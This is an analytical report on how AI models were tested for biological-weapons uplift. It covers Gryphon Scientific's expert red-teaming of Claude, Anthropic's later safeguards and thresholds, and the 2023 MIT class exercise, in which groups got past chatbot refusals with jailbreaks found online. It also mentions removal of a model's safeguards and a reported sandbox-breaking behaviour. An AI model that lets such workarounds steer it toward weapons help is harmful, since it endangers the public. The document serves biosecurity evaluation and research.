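Gryphon's scientists wrote several dozen questions covering the whole route to a biological weapon, asked the model each one at least ten times, and judged whether the answers were right. The model answered nearly all of them correctly some of the time, but it also made frequent mistakes. A second test suggested that newer models were improving quickly. Anthropic's chief executive drew on this work in July 2023 when he told the US Senate that the risk could become substantial within two to three years.

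### From crowdworkers to virologists

Anthropic had previously used crowdworkers, people paid to do short tasks online, to try to get harmful answers from its models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes that work and came with a dataset of 38,961 attacks. The crowdworkers attacked models of three sizes, each in four versions with different training or instructions. Among the versions trained on human feedback, larger models were harder to attack, while the other versions showed no clear trend with size. The harmful answers ranged from offensive language to subtler advice that was unethical but not violent.

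Crowdworkers can do this because most people recognize an insult, but very few can tell whether a description of a laboratory procedure would work. Someone without training can't distinguish a correct answer from a confident wrong one, so a crowdworker might report a frightening answer that was useless and overlook a dull sentence that solved a real problem. Collecting more attacks would not have helped, because Anthropic needed testers who already knew the right answers.

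In its July 2023 post, Anthropic traced its interest to AI researchers, who had "for some time" noted that models might gain abilities relevant to national security. It called biology a test project for a method that it hoped to reuse in other fields. This account fits Casagrande's statement that Anthropic approached Gryphon. The dates also fit. Casagrande said that Gryphon's work with AI developers began in February 2023, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2023), told senators in late July, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, that the company had spent the past six months on an intensive study with biosecurity experts.

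### The method, step by step

The experts and Anthropic's staff began with threat models, descriptions of how someone might cause harm and what they would need to know. They had to decide which information was dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate a model's answers would have to be, and how often, to matter. Because causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information, as Anthropic stressed, a single alarming answer is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

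Gryphon then turned the pathway into questions about what Casagrande called critical knowledge gaps, the points where an attacker would get stuck for lack of information. Its staff on the project had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity.

The testers asked Claude every question at least ten times through Anthropic's secure interface, which lacked the public product's monitoring, and assessed the answers. Neither Casagrande nor Anthropic described the scoring rules or said whether two people graded each answer independently. Gryphon seems to have both written the questions and judged the answers, which is normal in exploratory work but could lead graders to see what they expect.

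Anthropic reported more than 150 hours with the experts. That is at the top of the rough estimate of 40 to 150 hours for the biological testing of GPT-4, and Gryphon used the time more systematically because it repeated a fixed set of questions. If "several dozen" questions means 36 to 60, ten repetitions would have produced 360 to 600 answers. In 150 hours, the experts would have had 15 to 25 minutes for each answer, enough to read it closely and look something up but far too little to try anything in a laboratory. Neither account mentions any laboratory work.

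It is also unclear which models the findings describe. Anthropic launched Claude 2 in the United States in July 2023, as the project was ending, so the experts probably spent most of their time on earlier or unreleased versions. Casagrande wrote of "frontier LLMs" in general, and by December Gryphon was working with several developers, so some of his findings may be about other companies' models.

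### What the experts found

Casagrande reported that the models could give useful, accurate and detailed information at every step of the pathway. They could help trained scientists with the late stages, and help people with less training choose and obtain a pathogen, get past controls on access to it, and work out why an experiment had failed.

His most specific example concerned failed experiments. A team member who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic found that the models could solve common problems with that virus about as well as a postdoctoral researcher. This matters because a novice would normally need an experienced colleague for such help, and defenders of the tacit knowledge argument assume the novice won't have one. But the finding is one person's judgment about one virus, and it covers common problems, which other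 scientists are the most likely to have written about.

Anthropic sounded more cautious. It said models could sometimes produce expert-level knowledge, rarely in most of the areas it studied but more often in some. It thought a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and could even enable some tasks the attacker couldn't otherwise do. It said both effects were probably small at the time, but growing fairly fast.

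No one had measured either effect, and the same post listed a comparison with a search engine among the important experiments still to run. This gap particularly affects Amodei's Senate testimony that some steps require knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks," and that current systems could fill in some of those steps. OpenAI had made a weaker claim about GPT-4, that it could compile information that was public but hard to find. Claude mostly saved people time if OpenAI's description also fits it, but gave them something they could not have found for themselves if Amodei was right.

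Gryphon could not determine from its questions which description was correct. An expert's feeling that something isn't on the internet is some evidence that it isn't, but experts learn much of their field from colleagues and may not know what a patient outsider could find by searching.

### How a model can answer almost everything and still be unreliable

Casagrande said the models often made mistakes or invented answers but answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and some critical questions correctly nearly every time. Amodei said the models filled in the missing steps "incompletely and unreliably." The same set of answers can support both statements, though they sound contradictory.

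A language model's replies depend partly on chance, so it can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong a minute later. A hypothetical model with a 20% chance of answering any given question correctly would have about an 89% chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If Gryphon had asked such a model 40 questions ten times each, it could have expected at least one right answer to about 36 of them. It could then have truthfully reported that the model answered almost all of the questions correctly at least once, even though about four out of five answers were wrong.

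Suppose someone must complete seven steps, roughly the number of topics in Gryphon's questions, and accepts the model's first answer at each. Even a model that is right 80% of the time would get all seven right only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). The table extends this calculation, which uses invented figures.

| Chance that any one answer is right | At least one right answer in ten tries | Seven steps all right on the first try |
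|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 21% |
| 95% | Over 99.9% | 70% |

The middle column hardly changes once a model is right half the time, so a model that answers "almost all questions, at least sometimes" could be mediocre or excellent. The right-hand column stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. A model could therefore look useless as a guide for several generations and become a good one within one or two more. This is a reason to pay attention to early signs even when a model still fails at the whole task.

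An unreliable model is far more useful to someone who already knows a good deal of biology than to a beginner. With the 20% model, someone who can recognize a right answer and asks each question ten times has about a 45% chance of getting all seven right answers (0.89⁷ ≈ 0.45). Someone who accepts the first answer to each question has about one chance in 78,000.

The calculation assumes that each answer is independent, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. Gryphon evidently found few such cases, since about ten attempts were enough to get a correct answer to almost every question. A real person might also notice that a step had failed and go back, which would make the right-hand column too pessimistic.

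### Was the model getting better?

Gryphon and the developers also tried to find out how fast the models were improving. They put more than a dozen questions to versions that simulated how models had performed several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse.

Casagrande wrote that they asked these questions "10,000 times," which could mean 10,000 times each or 10,000 times altogether. With 13 questions, the first reading gives 130,000 answers for each version of the model, and the second gives about 770 answers per question. The difference matters little for judging the result. If the true rate of correct answers to a question were 20%, 770 attempts would usually measure it to within about three percentage points, while ten attempts could easily miss by 25 points. Luck could therefore produce an apparent trend in the main exercise, where Gryphon asked each question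 about ten times, but probably not in this one.

The bigger uncertainties are about what the test measured. A program probably did most of the grading, because there were too many answers for a team of experts to mark by hand. Anthropic said one aim of the project was to build automated tests from the experts' knowledge. Casagrande did not explain how the developers simulated the older models. They may have used smaller models, since Anthropic reported signs that its models did better as they got larger. But a small new model is not quite the same as an old one, because the developer may have trained it on newer material or by a better method.

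The choice of questions could have exaggerated the trend. If the testers favored questions that the current model answered well, an older version would tend to do worse on them even if the two were equally good overall. Casagrande didn't say how the testers chose the questions. But the difference was probably real, since general tests of language models also showed rapid improvement in those years.

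Casagrande thought the timing of the tests was lucky. He wrote that a year earlier, Gryphon would probably have concluded that the risk was low because the models did not understand scientific concepts. He also guessed that in 2024, models that could truly help an attacker "might already be available," which was a bolder forecast than Amodei's.

### The safeguards and the workshops

In response, Anthropic adjusted Claude's training so that the model could better distinguish harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. It did this with constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles. It also added classifiers, separate programs that check text for dangerous content and can block it. Amodei mentioned other systems for identifying and stopping users who broke the company's rules.

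These measures fit the finding that an attacker needs many correct pieces of information, because a filter can miss some of them and still be useful. If a filter let through half of all dangerous answers, for example, someone who asked seven questions once each would get all seven answers less than 1% of the time. But a user could ask again, so a company that relies on filters must also look for people who keep trying. Anthropic said that its training changes "meaningfully" reduced harmful answers, but it gave no figures. It had deployed both these changes and the filters in its public model by the end of July 2023.

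None of this could protect against other companies' models. Anthropic suspected that attackers could adapt openly available models if capable enough ones were released without similar testing.

Anthropic later hired Gryphon for a second project that looked beyond biological weapons. Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts and asked them which kinds of misuse would be most dangerous and what gaps in knowledge prevented each one. The scenarios included damage to ecosystems, harm to ethnic minorities, attacks on industries that depend on biology, interference with laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and the recovery of details that scientists had removed from sensitive papers. Casagrande said that Anthropic would use the results to train its models not to help with such misuse.

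The workshops addressed a weakness in the first project. Gryphon's original questions followed a single path to one kind of weapon, so a model trained only on that path could refuse all of them and still help with something else. But the workshop scenarios were the experts' opinions about what a future model might do, and nobody has reported that Claude could help with any of them in 2023.

By December 2023 Gryphon was also building tests that several developers could run repeatedly on new models. Casagrande said the main shortcoming of the work so far was that nobody had run a large enough comparison to show how much a model helps an attacker, or with what.

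### Amodei's forecast

Amodei testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee on July 25, 2023, the day before Anthropic published its post. He said current systems were showing the first signs of danger. The tests became famous through his forecast of a substantial risk that in two to three years AI systems would "fill in all the missing pieces" and let many more people carry out a large-scale biological attack.

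He based the timing on how fast the inputs to AI were growing. He wrote that a system's power depends roughly on the product of the number of chips used in training, their speed, and the efficiency of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Combined, these give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or at least 30 times over two years.

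Growth on that scale was a good reason to expect much better models, but it does not show how much better a model must be to supply every missing piece, or whether the last pieces are harder to supply than the first. For that part of the forecast, Amodei relied on the trend Gryphon had measured, which covered about a year and a little over a dozen questions.

His written testimony said the risk would arise "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place." According to the official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he left out that condition when he gave the forecast under oath, though he went on to say that Anthropic had introduced mitigations of its own. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had also left it out in his opening remarks, when he said that a number of the witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years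 away, and that it might be less.

The condition makes the forecast harder to check, because developers did put safeguards in place. "Substantial risk" is also a much weaker claim than a prediction that something will happen. The fairest test is whether any models between July 2025 and July 2026 could supply the missing knowledge with their safeguards removed. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own findings, so the company has largely been judging its own chief executive's forecast.

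### How the forecast fared

In March 2025, twenty months after the testimony, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* reported that the company's models were still below the level at which they would substantially increase the risk to national security. In one small study, novices using the newest model did somewhat better than people without a model, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Some of the experts who questioned the model saw improvement in parts of the process, while others found too many critical errors for an attack to succeed. On this evidence, Casagrande's suggestion that truly dangerous models might exist in 2024 was too early.

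The trend he had noticed continued. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below leading virologists to scoring comfortably above them on a test of laboratory problem-solving, the skill that had impressed Gryphon's former postdoc. SecureBio, one of the nonprofits where Kevin Esvelt worked, designed the test.

Anthropic changed its position two months later, when it released Claude Opus 4. It applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science education develop such weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution, since its tests had not shown that the model could give such help. The timing was close to Amodei's lower figure of two years.

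In the same account, published in September 2025, Anthropic reported the comparison it had called for in 2023. One group of participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon using only the internet, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefense experts graded the plans. The participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic said a similar experiment in 2023 had found no statistically significant difference.

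Being able to plan the work on paper doesn't mean being able to do it. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small trial in a real laboratory and saw no sign that Claude helped. But only eight people took part, and the tasks were basic. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so there was little room for Claude to make a difference. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people believe, but the trial was too small and too easy to show much about either question.

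By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds that each covered both chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which take rarer expertise to make. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

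CB-1 is the closer of the two to Amodei's forecast, because both concern an increase in the number of people who could carry out an attack. But "significantly help" is a lower standard than "fill in all the missing pieces," and Anthropic has not claimed to have shown that any model meets even the lower one. In its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from earlier that September, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model met it. Anthropic treats its models as if they do and protects them accordingly.

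The decision on CB-2 was based on weaknesses that Gryphon's staff would have recognized. Experts who questioned Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on the summaries of papers. It also made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. Casagrande had expected mistakes and invented answers to become less of a problem within a generation of models. Judging by the planning trials, they did become less frequent, but three years later some could still mislead a user who could not check the answer.

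In June 2026, a month before Amodei's three years were up, Anthropic came closest to saying that the danger had arrived. Its *Claude Fable 5* system card, which also covers the less restricted Mythos 5, says that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." Anthropic thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, whereas Amodei had warned mainly about people who lack money and skill.

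The wording of CB-2 had also changed shortly before. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new version requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists through the whole development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new version appears harder to meet, and a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might have met the old one.

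Outsiders have found it hard to tell where the CB-2 threshold lies. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his commentary on a November release, agreed that the newest model had not reached CB-2 but wanted to know what result would have counted. In the exercise he discussed, teams of experts worked on a problem with Mythos 5.2, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic had to use its judgment to weigh the increase in estimated time, which suggests rapid progress, against the low feasibility scores, which suggest that the results would not work.

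Amodei was broadly right about where the models were heading and about when his own company would start treating the risk as serious. No one has shown that any model could have supplied all the missing pieces by July 2026. Showing this would require watching novices do the practical work, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous material, and comparing those who used an unprotected model with those who had only the internet. Anthropic has a reason to rate the risk high, because warnings support its reputation for caution, and a reason to rate it low, because stricter safeguards make its products less useful to biologists.

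The safeguards have grown much broader since 2023. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the version open to everyone, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Organizations can apply for access to the less restricted version. But Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that for 11 months the filters did not cover Anthropic's exchanges with contractors.

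Some evidence suggests that people have tried to use Claude in the way Amodei feared. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. If Anthropic read their intentions correctly, the people seeking help had scientific training, and such users can get the most out of a model that is sometimes wrong.

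## What was Gryphon Scientific, and why did Anthropic turn to it?

Gryphon Scientific was a small consulting firm in Takoma Park, Maryland, that had assessed biological risks for the US government since 2005. Its scientists had the laboratory knowledge that Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers lacked, and long experience breaking threats into steps. That makes the choice reasonable, but neither Casagrande's statement to the Senate forum nor *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, a 2024 Bloomberg podcast episode about the tests, explains why Anthropic picked Gryphon over other biosecurity organizations.

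### The founder and the firm

Rocco Casagrande, the biochemist who founded Gryphon, ran the biological analysis laboratory for the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq from December 2002 to March 2003, according to MIT News. On March 14, 2003, less than a week before the US-led invasion, he gave a talk at MIT about the inspections. He thought Iraq's claim to have got rid of its weapons was "inconsistent with their previous behavior." American investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles.

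The jobs site Built In lists 62 employees in its undated entry *Gryphon Scientific*. The firm told job seekers that it relied mainly on published research, interviews and its staff's past experience in laboratories, policy offices and the field. It was a limited liability company with Casagrande as executive chair. Deloitte (2024) announced that it had bought the business but did not name the owners or say what it had paid them.

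Most of the firm's known clients were government agencies. G2Xchange, a commercial database of federal contractors, lists $72.8 million in prime contracts, which are held directly with the government. About 31% came from Washington Headquarters Services, which buys services for Pentagon offices, and 10% from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. Another 21% came from the Federal Emergency Management Agency and 10% from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). If the database is accurate, these shares suggest that biodefense made up a bit less than half of the firm's business, and that much of the rest was public health and emergency planning.

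The projects that Deloitte lists on its website, together with one from Gryphon's own slides, show the same mixture.

| Client | Project |
|---|---|
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | Screening nearly 200,000 titles of publications on COVID-19 for findings about workplace safety |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | A tool to predict how an outbreak would spread between countries |
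| CDC | A national survey of clinical laboratories' capacity to help with testing in an emergency |
| State Department | Cybersecurity training for high-containment laboratories in Africa and Southeast Asia |
| National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases | Software that finds vaccine misinformation online and explains the science |

### The gain-of-function study

The firm's best-known project assessed the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties. Scientists do this work to understand diseases and develop vaccines, but a modified virus could escape from a laboratory, and someone could misuse the published method. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some of these experiments on influenza viruses and coronaviruses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then gave Gryphon a $1.1 million contract for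 the assessment, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The results went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which was advising the government on whether and how to fund the research.

Casagrande's plan for the study, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presented in May 2015, assigned 14 of Gryphon's staff and another eight people from two subcontractors. The team interviewed 86 people (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016, *Additional Interview Data*). It finished a 1,001-page draft in December 2015 and the final report in April 2016.

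Gryphon had to estimate how much extra risk the modified viruses posed compared with unmodified ones, and whether other kinds of research could bring the same benefits. Casagrande (2016), which presented the results, calculated the risk of an accident by multiplying the probability of an infection outside containment, the probability of an outbreak that escapes local control, and the harm from a global outbreak.

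For the first part, Gryphon drew fault trees, diagrams that trace an infection back to the mistakes and equipment failures that could cause it. It used epidemic models for the other two parts. Many inputs were uncertain, so Gryphon ran the calculations repeatedly with values drawn from a plausible range.

*A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) explains how Gryphon calculated the pandemic risk from laboratory infections with seasonal flu. Gryphon estimated that about 2% of these infections would start a local outbreak and that about 20% of those outbreaks would become pandemics, so about 0.4% of infections would lead to a pandemic. To estimate the number of pandemics per year, it also needed to know how often laboratory workers catch the virus they study. It knew of no such infections in about 100 laboratories over 20 years.

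Gryphon therefore assumed that three infections had gone unnoticed. Three infections in 20 years, each with a 0.4% chance of causing a pandemic, would lead to one pandemic about every 1,700 years. Gryphon gave a range of 750 to 5,000 years. If there had been ten infections, the interval would fall from 1,700 years to 500.

NIH had asked for this kind of absolute estimate, but Gryphon put little trust in it. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, two of the firm's scientists, explained that missing data had forced them to give relative risks instead. They had found that human error caused most of the risk, but they could find only one set of error measurements from biological laboratories, so they had to borrow rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

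In the study, Gryphon also considered whether someone could misuse the results of the research. It first asked whether a modified virus would help an attacker more than an unmodified one. It then checked whether scientists had already published a way to make the modification, and considered who had the skill and motive to use it. If the method was already public, Gryphon counted the risk from further publication as zero. On that basis, it found little remaining risk of misuse for one of the two groups of viruses and significant risk for the other.

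### What the critics said

The board's working group generally found the study thorough and rigorous, according to the minutes of the board's January meeting (NSABB, 2016). The group also noted that Gryphon often compared modified viruses with an exceptionally deadly historical strain, which made the added risk look smaller, and that the report did not measure risks and benefits in comparable terms.

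Lynn Klotz, a scientist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, objected that Gryphon's estimate of absolute risk depended on a guess about infections. He also said that Gryphon had not given sources for much of its data and had ignored government records of accidents with other dangerous pathogens. He calculated, mostly from Gryphon's numbers, that one laboratory working with a modified flu virus for a year would cause an average of 16.4 deaths. That average reflects a tiny chance of a pandemic that would kill about 90 million people.

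Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who wanted the government to stop funding the riskiest experiments, did a similar calculation and got 54 deaths. His slides are included in *Discussion of NSABB Preliminary Findings and Draft Recommendations* (Berns and Kanabrocki, 2016). The two results differ mainly because Klotz assumed that a high-security laboratory would have 3% as many infections as an ordinary flu laboratory, while Lipsitch assumed 10%. Both percentages came from the same table in Gryphon's report. The difference supports Gryphon's view that the absolute numbers were too uncertain to rely on, but the results also show that even fairly optimistic assumptions could imply a large expected loss of life.

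Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had led some of the disputed experiments, thought Gryphon had overstated the danger of the work by ignoring the extra precautions taken by laboratories like his. Casagrande told the board that the absolute estimates were the weakest part of the study and that policy should not depend on them.

Another complaint, from Lipsitch, was that more than 80% of the people Gryphon interviewed about the benefits either did research on the viruses in question or funded it. Corey Meyer of Gryphon said the firm had tried to interview scientists who used only safer methods, but few had responded. The imbalance probably made the section on benefits too favorable, since people tend to see the value of their own field.

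David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, disputed the treatment of published information, arguing that new information, or new combinations of information, could still help someone do harm. Casagrande agreed that many of Relman's scenarios were possible, but thought an attacker would gain little from making a virus more contagious if it already spread very easily.

### What carried over to Claude

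Gryphon's questions for Claude divided a threat into stages in the same way, but covered a deliberate attack rather than an accident. The 2015 plan had also proposed to work out what resources, skill and tacit knowledge someone would need to repeat a published experiment. When Gryphon looked for knowledge gaps in the Claude project, it was studying much the same question from the attacker's side.

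Throughout its gain-of-function study, Gryphon compared modified viruses with unmodified ones, and new information with what anyone could already read. By that standard, a chatbot that repeats a textbook adds no risk. But the Claude tests had no baseline, and Gryphon did not return to comparison until the RAND trial.

Relman's objection looks stronger after the chatbot tests. OpenAI's worry that GPT-4 could compile scattered public information is a version of his point about combinations. If that is right, whether information is already published is a poor test of whether an answer is safe, because people may not find a fact in a specialist journal if they don't know to look for it.

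Outsiders also had much less to examine in the Claude tests than in the NIH study. Klotz could find the guess about three infections because Gryphon had published its reasoning in a thousand-page report, and the board invited critics to respond in public. Anthropic and Gryphon released neither the questions for Claude nor the answers. They had good reason to withhold them, but as a result nobody outside could check Gryphon's judgments as Klotz had.

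Government work had given the firm practice with sensitive material. Casagrande's 2015 plan described its method for judging threats from hostile people as typically relying on classified data, although another Gryphon scientist, Kavita Berger, later told the board that most of the study's security data came from public sources. In 2023 Casagrande again took his concerns to officials in private. Bloomberg reported that in April he carried a small black box into a government building next to the White House and showed officials test tubes of synthetic DNA that his team had selected with a chatbot's help. That month he also testified to Congress about laboratory safety, but his written remarks (Casagrande 2023, *Testimony Before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce*) do not mention AI.

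He knew the subject well, since Gryphon had helped develop federal guidance for companies that make synthetic DNA. But the demonstration was weak evidence of uplift, because Gryphon's own experts questioned the chatbot, and Bloomberg did not describe anyone attempting the same thing without the chatbot.

The firm had less obvious experience with language models. *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (Rush, 2023) describes the vaccine project, in which Gryphon turned about 3,500 publications into a searchable database and had a language model write explanations from it. Margaret Rush, the firm's chief scientific officer, did not say when that work began, so it may have come after the first tests of Claude. Keeping a model to trusted sources is also quite different from getting it to give dangerous answers, which Gryphon's experts had to learn to do while testing Claude.

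### Why Anthropic might have chosen it

Anthropic needed discretion as well as expertise, and Gryphon could offer both. As a contractor, it could also start work without setting up its own research program. A university laboratory might have had better virologists, but it would have been less used to secrecy and to thinking about attackers.

It is just as plausible that someone recommended Gryphon to Anthropic. Gryphon's clients included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supported both AI safety and biosecurity. The two companies therefore had acquaintances in common, but that does not show that anyone introduced them.

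Casagrande told senators that he was "surprised and dismayed" by how much the models could do. If he meant it, he was not already convinced that they were dangerous before the tests, which fits his statement that Anthropic made the first approach. But Gryphon also stood to gain from the concern its findings raised, because worried developers and governments would pay for more tests.

### More developers, then Deloitte

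By October 2023, eight months after it began working with AI developers, Gryphon listed three leading developers as clients, along with the US government and the government of another G7 country. Rush did not name the companies, but Anthropic was presumably one, and OpenAI, which published its study with Gryphon three months later, was probably another. Rush was looking for partners on a research program run by a US intelligence agency, so she had a strong reason to present the firm's expertise favorably.

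Her slides describe tests for new models and also "red lines," levels of ability at which a model's risk would probably outweigh its benefits to science and society. Setting these lines requires weighing risks against benefits, as in the gain-of-function study, and raises that study's main difficulty again. The board had found Gryphon's risks and benefits hard to compare even for a narrow set of experiments, and a general-purpose chatbot has far more uses to consider.

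Deloitte announced on April 29, 2024, that it had acquired substantially all of Gryphon's assets and that Gryphon's team would join its consulting business. Casagrande moved too, and Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*, an archive of the firm's reports, gives a Deloitte address for him. Deloitte promoted Gryphon's experience in AI safety as an attraction of the purchase but directed most of its announcement at federal health agencies. Neither the announcement nor Deloitte's list of Gryphon's past projects mentions Anthropic or any other AI developer.

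## What did the MIT class exercise show?

In the spring of 2023, about ten people without scientific training spent an hour getting public chatbots to describe much of how to obtain a dangerous virus. The exercise showed that the chatbots' safeguards were weak. It did not test whether the participants could have followed the instructions, or whether they would have learned less from a search engine. A follow-up study that October showed that someone could cheaply remove the safeguards from a publicly downloadable model, but it did not include a comparison with a search engine either.

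### An hour in class

The exercise took place in a course called Safeguarding the Future. MIT Media Lab's *Spring 2023 Media Arts and Sciences Course List* (2023) lists Kevin Esvelt and the journalist Michael Specter as the teachers. Soice and colleagues did not say when the session took place, but the participants used GPT-4, so it was probably between that model's release in mid-March and the paper's publication on June 6.

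The exercise had three groups of three or four people, including some of the course's instructors. Nobody with graduate-level training in science took part. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) called the students undergraduates, but the paper doesn't. Two of its authors were at a business school and a graduate school of design, so some participants may have been graduate students.

Each group shared one computer and could ask GPT-4 25 questions. It could also use GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models. The task was to get the chatbots to guide the group through choosing, designing and obtaining an agent likely to cause a pandemic. At the end of the hour, each group reported what it had found and how much work it had put into wording its requests. Soice and colleagues based their paper on these reports.

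| Category | What the groups reported |
|---|---|
| Candidate agents | Four viruses; two came up in every group and the other two in one group each |
| Routes of acquisition | Which ways of getting a sample were closed to an ordinary person and which might be open |
| Equipment and materials | Common laboratory goods, available new or used, and some information about suppliers' checks on orders |
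| Protocols | Links to published protocols and to papers that had used them |
| Outside help | One group asked how someone without the skills could get the work done, and received a suggestion |
| Refusals | Occasional; two groups got past them with jailbreaks they found online, and the third met none |

The chatbots also gave some discouraging answers, most of which were correct. They described only one of the four viruses as certain to cause a new pandemic, and explained why it would be difficult to make. They left out another requirement that would have made the task even harder.

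The finding on refusals is the strongest because it doesn't depend on a baseline. OpenAI and other developers had trained some of these models to withhold dangerous information, and people with no special skill got it anyway. A few successes show that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it does.

The paper's abstract makes two claims that go beyond its results section. The first is that the chatbots explained how to troubleshoot protocols. The results section has no example of this, and the students did not have time to ask a chatbot to take them through a protocol. The second is that the chatbots named certain suppliers. The results section describes only general information that could help someone look for them.

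### What the exercise could not measure

Soice and colleagues acknowledged most of the weaknesses. They called their work "a qualitative classroom exercise" and said it lacked repeated prompts and detailed records. Without a full record, nobody can count the wrong answers or tell which chatbot gave each right answer. Each group could ask GPT-4 only 25 questions, so weaker models may have supplied much of the results.

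The only repetition came from having three groups. Suppose a chatbot would bring up a particular virus in 40% of such sessions. All three groups would report it about 6% of the time (0.4³ = 0.064), so even a unanimous result is weak evidence of how reliably the chatbots behaved. If only one group reported something, such as the suggestion about outside help, the true rate could be almost anything.

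The participants could also use search engines on their own devices, as an attacker would, so some of what they learned may not have come from a chatbot. No group was limited to a search engine, so there is no way to tell how much came from each source. Such weaknesses were common in the field. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, Hooker and colleagues found that existing studies were often speculative or limited in their methods and transparency.

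The participants had also heard experts discuss biological risk, so they already knew about deliberate pandemics. The syllabus for the following year, MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2024), includes a class by Esvelt on how individuals could misuse biotechnology, with his own 2022 paper on the subject as required reading. If the 2023 course was similar, the students had a rough idea of how such misuse could work before they used the chatbots. Someone without any background might have asked worse questions.

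### Would chatbots make pandemic agents "widely accessible"?

Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make agents capable of causing a pandemic "widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified," including to people with little or no laboratory experience. However, they thought none of the four viruses was a likely means of starting a pandemic on purpose. One would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but they judged it out of reach for non-scientists. The others might not spread well enough or would meet existing immunity. They thought the public was protected mainly because nobody had yet published a better candidate.

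The exercise gives little support for that view, because the participants also lacked the necessary laboratory skills, and nobody tried to order anything, hire anyone or carry out a procedure. Soice and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that published protocols are very detailed and that an unskilled person could get outside help. Both points are plausible, but they concern later steps that the exercise didn't test.

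Later evidence is mixed. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes research, including a study backed by AI companies, which found that chatbots can help novices learn some laboratory skills but were not particularly helpful with the full range of tasks needed to make a virus from scratch. The second finding counts against the claim for the models studied, though not necessarily for newer ones.

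Esvelt has since been more restrained about what existing models can do. In February 2024, he, Gopal and Jeyapragasan told NIST, a US standards agency, that current models "do not seem to significantly increase biological risk" but were advancing rapidly (*Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities*). They cited the RAND and OpenAI studies, which had a baseline, unlike the class exercise.

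In a May 2025 presentation to the California Assembly, *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, Esvelt said that models could give most malicious actors only limited aid, partly because few users could correct the models' errors. He expected substantial uplift within one to three years if progress continued at the same rate. The 2023 claim is therefore best read as a forecast.

Soice and colleagues also proposed a remedy that the exercise did not test. They estimated that developers could remove nearly all of the risk by excluding fewer than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, from their training data. Esvelt told the California Assembly two years later that many developers had a list of such papers, but that nobody had tested whether removing them worked. He also pointed out that a user could give the missing papers to the model.

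Two US senators cited the MIT class exercise when they asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to look into AI and biological weapons, according to Science|Business, a news site on research policy.

### Kevin Esvelt's background

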